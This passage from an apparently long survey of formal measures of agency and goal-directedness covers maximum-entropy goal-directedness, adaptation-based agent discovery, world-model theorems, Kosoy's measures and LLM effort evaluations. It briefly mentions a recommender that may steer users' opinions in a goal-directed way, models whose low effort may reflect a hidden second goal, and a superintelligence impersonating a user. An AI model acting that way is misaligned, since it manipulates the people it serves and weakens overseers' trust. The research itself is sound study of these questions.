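The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the class includes utility functions on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards the system for doing what it does. The mouse that always goes left would score 1 bit for wanting to go left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the actions out, and they say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. If the variable that the system cares about is left out, the score will be misleadingly low.

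### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

Replacing U with aU + b, for any a other than 0, leaves the score unchanged. A measure that fixed β at 1 would depend on the scale of the utilities. The agent in the dark room of an earlier section had a similar fault, since its choice changed when its utilities were tripled. With β fixed at 1, a perfect mouse's choices would have an average log-probability of −0.18 bits, but −0.026 bits if we doubled all the utilities, so the mouse would seem keener on cheese only because we had changed the scale. MEG avoids this because it uses the best β, which halves when the utilities double.

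The score ranges from 0 to the sum of log n over the system's decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the single best or single worst policy for the goal. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options. For example, ten decisions with four options each allow up to 20 bits.

The score is 0 if the system's decisions have no causal effect on anything the utility function depends on. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the baseline, uniform guessing.

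There is also a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose a woman is saving for a summer holiday, and her saving affects whether she goes only by changing her bank balance at the end of May. We give each balance a utility equal to the probability that someone with that balance goes on holiday. Every way of saving then has the same expected utility whether we assign utility to the holiday or to the balance, so the maximum-entropy policies for the holiday are also maximum-entropy policies for the balance. She therefore scores at least as high for some utility function on the balance as for the holiday. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we needn't look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of goals, since an agent with goals for next week will also appear to have goals for tomorrow. For the same reason, a high score for the balance doesn't tell us whether she wants the money for its own sake.

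### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind also blows the agent up one square. The reward is 10 at the goal square, −10 at a cliff square and −1 at any other square.

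In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took a random action some fraction of the time. At 10%, the agent scored 2.4 nats for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

In the second experiment, they made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four, and scored the best policy for each version, again in nats:

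| Goal squares | Actual reward | Best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The values in the middle column mostly fall as the goal gets larger, because more policies do well and doing well is therefore weaker evidence of trying. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares explains its path better than the reward that produced it. In the first row, the search found a worse explanation than the actual reward, which shows that the search gives only a lower bound.

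The drop from 37.8 for perfect play to 2.4 with 10% random moves is surprisingly steep, since the mouse with 10% mistakes keeps more than half its score. This is probably because a random step beside the cliff can be a very serious mistake. The formula gives serious mistakes an extremely low probability unless β is low, and with a low β it predicts the rest of the path badly. If so, an agent that pursues a goal well but occasionally makes a serious mistake can score as if it hardly has the goal.

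MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. Calculating the score requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of past behaviour is not enough, and large problems may need too much computation. The score also depends on the situations the system meets. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that always goes left would score 1 bit for cheese, even though it would still go left if the cheese were moved to the right. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

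### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition by changing the mouse's maze, first by removing the cheese. All ways of moving are then equally good for getting cheese, so they argue that the definition cannot distinguish random wandering from seeking cheese, and that it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. The theorem about goals a system cannot affect answers this objection, since every mouse in that maze scores 0 for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is not a problem if the score measures evidence, because 0 bits just means that the mouse's movements are no evidence about its interest in cheese.

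A more awkward case is the mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze for cheese and also scores 0, like the prisoner in the locked cell who wants to get out. We can give this mouse a positive score by modelling the maze as one that might have contained cheese, since searching then raises expected utility, but we would then be scoring the mouse on mazes it isn't in.

In the next version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the theorem applies here depends on what "affecting" the utility means. Someone could reasonably draw a causal diagram with an arrow from the mouse's movement to its fate, and the theorem as stated would then not apply. But its proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is still true with the arrow, so the score is 0 either way. If the mouse cares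 how soon it arrives, its choices do affect its utility, and a positive score is correct.

### Two mice

None of the proved properties helps with the third case, in which two mice look for the same cheese and each can smell it and see what the other decides. If each decision depends on the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the standard way of calculating probabilities from it no longer works. If the mice are competing, one that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has tools for these problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

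Part of this difficulty arises because two simultaneous choices depend on each other. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, this circularity disappears. We can then hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the environment and score the other mouse as usual. A mouse that walks away from the cheese to lure its rival into a dead end would get credit, because the trick raises its expected utility against that rival. But the score would still be relative to one opponent, and it could change completely if that opponent learned to ignore the bluff. This limits the measure's use for AI systems that constantly deal with people and other AI systems.

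### How finely to describe the goal

The granularity problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise applies here too. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition unless someone first defines the goals precisely, which is rarely practical outside toy examples.

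MEG gives an answer in such cases, but not always a good one. Suppose a maze has four arms, one with cheddar, one with brie and two empty, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar. If we take its goal to be cheese of any kind, the best prediction divides the probability equally between the two cheese arms, and the mouse scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If we take its goal to be cheddar, it scores 2 bits. The finer description scores higher, which is right if the mouse prefers cheddar but wrong if it always takes the first arm where it smells cheese and the cheddar happens to be there. Moving the cheeses around would show which is true, but for any set of tests there are other descriptions that fit equally well. Adding variables to the class can raise the highest score but never lower it, and if we keep adding them we eventually include the system's own actions. For the same reason, the CliffWorld agent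 scored higher for the nearest goal squares than for the whole goal.

Problems like these lead Rajcic and Søgaard to conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They would rather put many agents in a realistic simulation and watch how persistent behaviour develops, without first deciding what the goals are. They compare this with training pilots in a simulator.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is largely compatible with MEG. MacDermott and colleagues base their score on the intentional stance and describe it as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them and don't apply the measures too widely. Their alternative has the same problem, because someone watching a simulation still has to decide what an agent is persistently pursuing.

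### Reading a network's activations

If behaviour fits too many goals, an obvious next step is to look inside the system. Xu and Rivera's classifiers do this for language models by reading internal activations. Besides their copies of the 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B, they tried the classifier on a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. This method gives one signal per text, so the classifier should rate the model as having learned from rare rewards. It did so with about 66% accuracy, a result Xu and Rivera call tentative.

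Xu and Rivera found more reason for doubt in a simpler system, Taxi, a small game in which a driver picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on rewards in nearly every state and 50 on rewards in about 1% of states, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups. They then damaged some competent policies by changing 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should have dropped sharply, but the classifier's ratings barely changed. Xu and Rivera take this as evidence against their classifiers, which they suspect were detecting something simpler, such as how often a policy stays in the same state. They add that there is no agreed set of goal-directed policies to check a classifier against, so even a success would be hard to interpret.

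Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal mechanisms, so a classifier trained on one may not recognise the goal in the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might reliably find cheese by tracking only something yellow, in which case nothing inside it would represent cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then used a second classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance.

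That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier read raw weights, and many different arrangements of weights can compute the same function. Xu and Rivera read activations, which reflect much more directly what a network is doing with a particular input. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

### How hard a model tries

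All the measures so far confuse wanting with ability. A mouse that loves cheese but has a poor sense of smell gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it by

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full capability − random performance).

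In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Suppose there are five blocks, with heights between 5 and 10 centimetres. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. If a model can estimate heights almost perfectly when that is its only task, but its towers average 16.5 centimetres, it scores (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17.5 − 15) = 0.6. Another model that builds the same towers, but is so bad at estimating heights that 16.5 is the best it could do, would score 1.

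To find the performance at full capability, Everitt and colleagues test each skill separately and then simulate a model that uses every skill as well as it did in those tests. For the tower, they take the errors a model made when it only had to estimate heights, add them to the true heights and choose the two blocks that appear tallest. They did this for four tasks, of which the tower was the first. In the second, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, they had to build such towers while some of their actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appeared. In the fourth, they had to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

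The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most failed to use their full capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

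The score differed from plain performance. When given a building plan, GPT-4o could carry it out almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan, so its score was lower than theirs. The models came in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what it could have built.

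The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, since otherwise the separate tests would underestimate their abilities. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and measuring each block only once would serve that goal. A low score may then mean that the model has a second goal, rather than that it is only weakly directed at the first, and these two findings have very different implications for safety.

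Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for capability could in principle deal with the stone and the black hole. But if a system's choices make no difference, its actual performance, its performance at random and its performance at full capability are all the same, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. No score is perhaps better than a wrong one, but it leaves these cases unclassified.

### Mistakes that make sense on the model's own map

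A system can also fail because it is wrong about the world, like the drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for such failures by examining both a model's behaviour and its activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. All its moves were optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

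When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually help in games. This is an example of the granularity problem in a real system, since "reach the goal" describes most of the model's behaviour and "reach the goal, and get keys" describes a little more.

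They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before the model began to reason. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. It reconstructed walls less accurately. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues therefore attribute a substantial share of the failures to the model's inaccurate representation of the grid rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

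This is the section's most useful idea for judging real systems, but the evidence for it is still limited. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, by about 87% to 82.5% averaged over grid sizes, so the reconstruction is at best an imperfect copy of whatever the model uses to choose its moves. When the researchers altered the activations at a single layer in the positions they had been reading, the model's choices didn't change. Alterations had an effect only when made across all layers at once, and only at certain other positions. The activations contain information about the grid, but nobody has yet shown that the model relies on that information where the researchers found it.

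### The four test systems

None of these papers works through all four test systems, so most of these results for MEG are inferred from its definition. The stone has only one option, and log 1 is 0, so it scores 0 for every goal. The chess engine should score high for the goal of winning, though calculating its exact score would require knowing the value of every position. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and 40 turns in a game, the maximum is roughly 200 bits, and the engine falls short of it because it makes mistakes. The lookup table makes the same moves, so it gets the same score.

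If the thermostat decides once a minute whether to heat the room, and one choice is always better for keeping the room near 20 degrees, it scores the maximum of 1 bit a minute. After four hours it has 240 bits, more than the engine can get from a game of chess. It scores this high because MEG compares it only with random guessing, which a one-line rule can beat. If someone wires the thermostat to a cooler, it makes the worst choice every time but still scores 1 bit a minute, unless we use the version of MEG with a minus sign.

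## Agency as adapting when the effects of actions change

A thermostat wired to a cooler makes the wrong choice every minute and never changes its rule, yet it gets a full score on maximum entropy goal-directedness. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes it by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set them differently if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe also suits its situation well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

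Kenton and colleagues argue that this definition corrects two faults in Orseau's method of comparing agents with devices. That method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may classify the rock as an agent. It also measures agency by how well a goal compresses the behaviour, which hardly works for a system that makes one choice between two options, because the description of that choice is already as short as possible. The new definition can still apply to such a system, because the system can switch options when their consequences change.

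### Changing what actions do

The paper's simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for the cheese and 0 for an empty square. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

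A *causal graph* of this game has one arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to its utility. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, in place of its usual causes, which is different from observing the variable. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes a fire more probable, but making smoke with a smoke machine doesn't.

Moving the mouse by hand to the right-hand square is an intervention on its position. This can't show whether the mouse adapts, because it has already chosen. We need to change how the ice works and let the mouse find out before it chooses. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a variable for each of the three original ones, called its *mechanism*, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is p, the mechanism for utility is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision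 rule.

To make the distinction concrete, they imagine putting the mouse in the same grid over and over. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every run, so the mouse can learn about it. The experimenter waits to see which rule the mouse settles on. An intervention on an ordinary variable applies to a single run, and the mouse can't prepare for it.

Here "policy" means the rule the mouse follows within one run. Across all the runs, the mouse may follow a single fixed policy (in the sense this report has used so far) that includes learning from earlier runs. Whether a system changes its policy therefore depends partly on where we divide its history into runs.

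### Finding the decision and the utility

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that takes the results of such experiments and works out which variables are decisions and which are utilities. It has three steps:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed, vary the first and see whether the second responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Suppose we change p from 0.75 to 0.25. Choosing right now gets the cheese with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7, so the mouse learns to go left, and we draw an arrow from p to its decision rule. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 has the same effect, so we draw another arrow from q.
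2. Check which of these arrows are *terminal*, meaning that the system cares about the variable for its own sake. First, cut the variable off from everything it affects and see whether the system still responds to its mechanism. If the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to p, so that arrow isn't terminal. Utility affects nothing further, so the response to q remains. Second, cut off the effects of the choice itself. The response to q should now disappear, because the choice can no longer get the mouse any cheese. If the response remained, the rule would be changing for some reason other than its consequences.
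3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. The mouse's choice is a decision and the cheese is a utility. Its position is neither, because the mouse cares about it only as a means to the cheese.

They prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions, some of them demanding. The system must adopt the best rule after every change, and must never switch between equally good rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Detecting only the decisions requires much less, but the procedure may then also label other things as decisions.

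One of the assumptions also excludes some important cases. If a robot and a human share the same utility, as in some proposals for safe AI, the procedure counts them as one agent. It can miss an agent whose choices affect its own utility only through another agent's reaction to its policy.

The procedure can correct diagrams that people draw by hand. An earlier safety proposal had a content recommender maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than real clicks, so that it would have no reason to change those opinions. Its diagram seemed to confirm this. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would usually build the user model from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, which would change the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender may therefore be influencing people's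 opinions in a goal-directed way.

### The thermostat and its designer

If someone replaces the heater connected to a finished thermostat with a cooler, the thermostat keeps following the same rule and turns the cooler on when the room is too cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would probably have reversed the rule if they had known about the cooler.

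The result depends on when the heater changes. If the model covers only the device, we change the heater after the device's rule is fixed, and find no arrow from the heater's mechanism to the rule. If the model includes the designers, we change the heater before they choose the rule, and there is an arrow. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, where most trained policies are frozen, so only the training process adapts to a different environment. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

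"Discovering Agents" doesn't discuss lookup tables, but its reasoning also applies to a table of a chess engine's moves. Suppose the rules change so that a player who forces stalemate wins. A finished table would still list the old moves. If the rules had changed earlier, and someone had filled in the table by running an engine programmed with the new rule, many entries would have been different. The table alone therefore fails the test of adapting when the effects of actions change, but the table together with the process that filled it passes.

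However, the test is easy to pass if we include the creator. If a plumber cut the rock to fit the pipe, then the rock and the plumber together form an agent, because the plumber would have cut a bigger rock for a wider pipe. This is correct, but it doesn't help us predict what the rock will do without the plumber. Safety researchers have the same problem with a trained AI model, since they mostly worry about what it will do after training. A language model can still adapt when its weights are frozen. For example, if it reads in an error message that a command now deletes files, it can stop using that command.

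The test also can't easily distinguish a system that is indifferent to the outcome from one that is unaware of the change. A person who hadn't heard about the rewiring would also turn up the heating, at least for a while. Kenton and colleagues require that the system be able to find out about the change. This is easy with humans because we can tell them, but a thermostat senses only the temperature. A thermostat that detected the room getting colder whenever it called for heat and reversed its rule would pass.

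As with MEG, the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility, as if the mouse liked being on the right for its own sake.

### A disagreement about a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton's procedure because someone has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and because it gives only a yes or no answer. Their own measure gives a different result for a model of a mouse. Kenton's procedure finds an agent if the model includes mechanism variables and none if it doesn't, although the mouse is the same in both cases.

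The two-arm maze from the previous section, where the mouse smells which arm has the cheese, shows why. An ordinary causal graph shows that the cheese's position affects the mouse's choice, and that both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. This graph has no arrows between mechanisms, so Kenton's procedure has nothing to label. MEG needs only the ordinary variables, so it can still score the mouse.

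The labels can be arbitrary. If the cheese stays in one arm for a hundred runs and then moves to the other, we could call its position either a mechanism or an ordinary variable. But the extra experiments are still useful, because a mouse that always goes left can get a full score on MEG if the cheese is always on the left. In Kenton's test, we would move the cheese for many runs and find that the mouse doesn't follow it. MacDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that interventions of this kind might separate true goals from spurious ones.

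### Two treatments

A system that keeps succeeding after such changes seems to need some knowledge of how its surroundings work. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a patient and gets a utility of 1 for a cure. A hidden yes-or-no variable determines which treatment works. The experimenter sets it to "yes" with probability α, tells the agent the value of α, and observes which treatment the agent chooses as α changes.

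Suppose treatment A can cure only patients with "yes", treatment B can cure only patients with "no", and the agent estimates these cure rates as a and b. Treatment A then has an expected utility of αa, and treatment B has (1 − α)b. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, their expected utilities must be equal at that point, so 0.4a = 0.6b, and a is 1.5 times b.

A second experiment gives the actual numbers. The experimenter sets the hidden variable to "no" for everyone, then intervenes so that treatment A cures a known fraction of patients anyway. If the agent switches to A when that fraction reaches 0.6, it must put the cure rate of B at 0.6, and so the cure rate of A for "yes" patients at 0.9. The agent's choices alone are therefore enough to infer what it in effect believes about both treatments.

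We can infer slightly less from an agent whose choices are slightly worse than optimal. If its cure rate may be up to 3 percentage points below the best possible, its switching point could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.42, and we can say only that a is between 1.38 and 1.63 times b.

### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this method into a general theorem. The agent observes some variables in its environment, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on both the decision and the environment. The experimenter knows the utility function and can apply *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as a constant or, for a yes-or-no variable, the opposite value. The experimenter can also mix interventions at random and hide some of the agent's observations, but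 always tells the agent which intervention applies. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy under that intervention.

They prove that, for almost all such environments, an agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect its utility if its regret is at most δ under each of these interventions. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is 0 when δ is 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent has no regret, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities exactly. If it has some regret, weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

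They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these interventions. So the information needed to adapt well to these interventions is equivalent to a causal model of the environment.

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the agent to do well under many changes that call for different decisions. This avoids a weakness in the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which is often said to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt note that the 1970 theorem shows only that some best controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be a constant, so a controller that does the same thing in every state could count as a model.

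The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced environments. Suppose one variable affects only how widely another varies, not its average, and the agent's utility depends on that average. The best decision then does not depend on the first variable, so no experiment on the agent can reveal the connection between the two variables.

A more serious restriction is that the decision must not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility. The theorem covers predictions and diagnoses but not the mouse on ice, whose choice changes where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended, since they made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't see. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who must make good decisions at once, without experimenting, after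 moving to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. No doctor could cope with every possible change, but Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

The method also needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments it would need if each one showed only one action sampled from the agent's policy.

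### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and change the goal instead. Here actions do affect the environment's state. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent sees the current one, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of each action's effects never change. A simple goal is to reach some state next, or eventually. Simple goals can be chained, to be achieved in order, and combined into either-or goals. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest chain. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

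The proof uses either-or goals whose two halves can't both be achieved, so the agent has to choose which half to pursue. For example, suppose a machine has a lever that sometimes releases a coin, and the agent must pull it ten times. Its goal is either to press a red button before pulling and get at most k coins, or to press a blue button before pulling and get more than k. The button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely. If a perfect agent presses blue when k is 6 and red when k is 7, the probability of a coin on each pull is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More pulls would narrow the range.

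Write P for the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and P̂ for the estimate extracted from the agent's policy. The theorem says that, for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a fixed failure rate, the bound on the error shrinks as 1/√n, so making the chains four times as long halves it. If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.1 for chains of 501 steps and 0.05 for chains of 2,001. Even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

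Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound for the same agent at 501 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may have no useful estimate of how often the event happens. This matters for using the extracted model to check an AI system's plans for safety, as Richens and colleagues suggest, because many accidents are rare events.

They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next state needn't have learned any of this. It can be optimal for all those goals whatever a given transition probability is, so knowing its policy doesn't narrow down that probability.

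The theorem's assumption is strict, because if the agent always fails at even one goal, δ equals 1 and the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which fell at about the same 1/√n rate. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and requires success only at goals that combine two subgoals.

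Comparing the two theorems shows that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. If two features of the environment always change together, the agent can plan perfectly by knowing that they do. It only needs to know which feature causes the other if somebody intervenes on one of them.

### A model in the policy or in the machine

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model in training. This is right in the sense that anyone with enough access to the agent's policy could calculate a model from it. It doesn't imply that the agent contains a model that it consults when planning, and they say that the theorem doesn't show how, or whether, an agent uses the model. For example, a table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and their algorithm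 would extract an accurate model from it, although the table contains no predictions. Such a table would be too large to build for any interesting environment, so a real system has to produce the same actions with far less storage. It's a natural guess that it does this with something resembling a model, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The extracted model also describes the actual environment, so it can miss things the agent knows. An agent with an excellent model but poor planning may fail too often for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm extracts that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a model.

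Finding out what a system represents requires experiments on its internals. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence that a network uses a model than any theorem about its behaviour.

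Kenton's definition separates the chess engine from the lookup table, although this is again an inference. If the engine reads the rules of chess from a file, someone can change the file so that forcing stalemate wins, and the engine's search will find different moves at once. The table has no such file. An engine with the rules built into its code would not adapt either, unless someone rewrote the code. A larger table, with a separate list of moves for each set of rules, would meet the definition for every set it covers. The stone does not meet it, since no change in its surroundings would give it a different policy.

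## Agency as outperforming simple policies

Maximum entropy goal-directedness overrates the thermostat because it compares systems only with random guessing. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed two stricter measures. The first is based on the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do as well as the system, and the second on the length of the shortest program that would do as well.

### Doing better than a random policy

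The first measure appears in *PreDCA*, an overview of a talk in which Kosoy set out an alignment protocol of that name. For an agent G and a utility function U,

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)].

Here π is a policy drawn at random, U(G) is the expected utility of the agent's own policy, and U(π) is the expected utility if the agent followed π instead. As Kosoy has noted, this is close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which counts outcomes rather than policies.

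A high g isn't enough, because any system does very well by some utility function. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the description complexity of U. The system's agency with respect to U is

g(G|U) − K(U).

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has four possible moves at each of ten steps, and it takes the only sequence of moves that gets it to its charging dock in time. There are 4^10, or 2^20, possible sequences. If a random policy picks each move with equal probability, it has a 1 in 2^20 chance of doing as well as the robot, so g is 20 bits. If "reach the dock" takes 8 bits to describe, the robot's agency is 12 bits.

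Policies that only match the agent's performance also lower g. If half of all policies would have reached the dock, g is 1 bit, and if all of them would have, g is 0.

*Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, a post by a team of trainee alignment researchers, gives Kosoy's formula with two further ingredients that someone has to choose. One is the baseline, which says how likely each policy is to come up in the random draw. The other is a prior over environments, which we need in order to calculate expected utility. (IBP is Kosoy's framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about, and the formula there also has to locate the agent in a description of the universe.)

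The prior allows the prisoner in the locked cell to have a positive g. Every policy fails in his actual cell, but trying every way out does better than most policies under a prior in which some cells have weak doors. As with the mouse in the empty maze, this means scoring him on situations he isn't in.

In the PreDCA protocol, an AI would use this measure to identify its user. Infinitely many programs could have produced the behaviour it has observed, and it would choose the one with the highest g − K(U). It would also reject any candidate whose g lies outside the range expected of humans, since a much higher value might mean that a superintelligence was trying to impersonate the user.

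### The table that is good at being a table

*PreDCA* explains the penalty with the example of a table. A table scores extremely well on the utility function that assigns 1 to its exact state and 0 to every other. Suppose that state takes a million bits to describe, and the baseline gives it a probability of 2^−1,000,000. Then g is a million bits. But the utility function has to contain the description of the table, so K(U) is also about a million bits, and the difference is close to zero.

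The same subtraction rules out the all-purpose utility function from the section on preference, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does. One of Kosoy's readers doubted this, because a short program can turn that utility function into the policy, so the policy can never be much more complex than the utility function. Kosoy agreed that this was true of the contrived function and said this is why her measure excludes it. A policy counts as agentic only if a utility function much simpler than the policy explains it.

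But the penalty works only with a suitable baseline. Suppose a program is 1,000 bits long and makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices. If the baseline makes every sequence of choices equally likely, a random policy matches the program with probability 2^−5000. The contrived utility function then has a g of 5,000 and a complexity of about 1,000, so the program gets about 4,000 bits of agency for wanting to do exactly what it does. A machine that answered "no" 5,000 times would get nearly 5,000 bits. Another reader raised the same objection, saying that if his life contains more actions than the bits needed to specify his brain, the formula would imply that he wants to act exactly like a copy of himself.

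A baseline that favours short programs avoids this. If a program of n bits has a weight of 2^−n, the 1,000-bit program is drawn with probability at least 2^−1000. Its g therefore cannot exceed 1,000, and the contrived utility function gives no advantage. A program that always answers "no" might be only 10 bits long, which limits its g to 10. Kosoy uses such a baseline in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where she also sets out her second measure.

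### Counting the bits of the simplest equal

The Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, takes a policy and scores it without being told its goal or its beliefs. Kosoy also writes it as g, but this report will call it ADAM to keep the two apart:

ADAM(π) = sup over U, M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

The minimum is over every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π, under the utility function U and the prior given by M. "Sup" means the highest value, or the limit if no value is highest. M is a universal Turing machine, which can be thought of as a programming language. Each language gives its own Solomonoff prior, so choosing M attributes beliefs to the agent. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe U and M together.

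The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function and a language, and work out the expected utility of the policy.
2. Find the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well.
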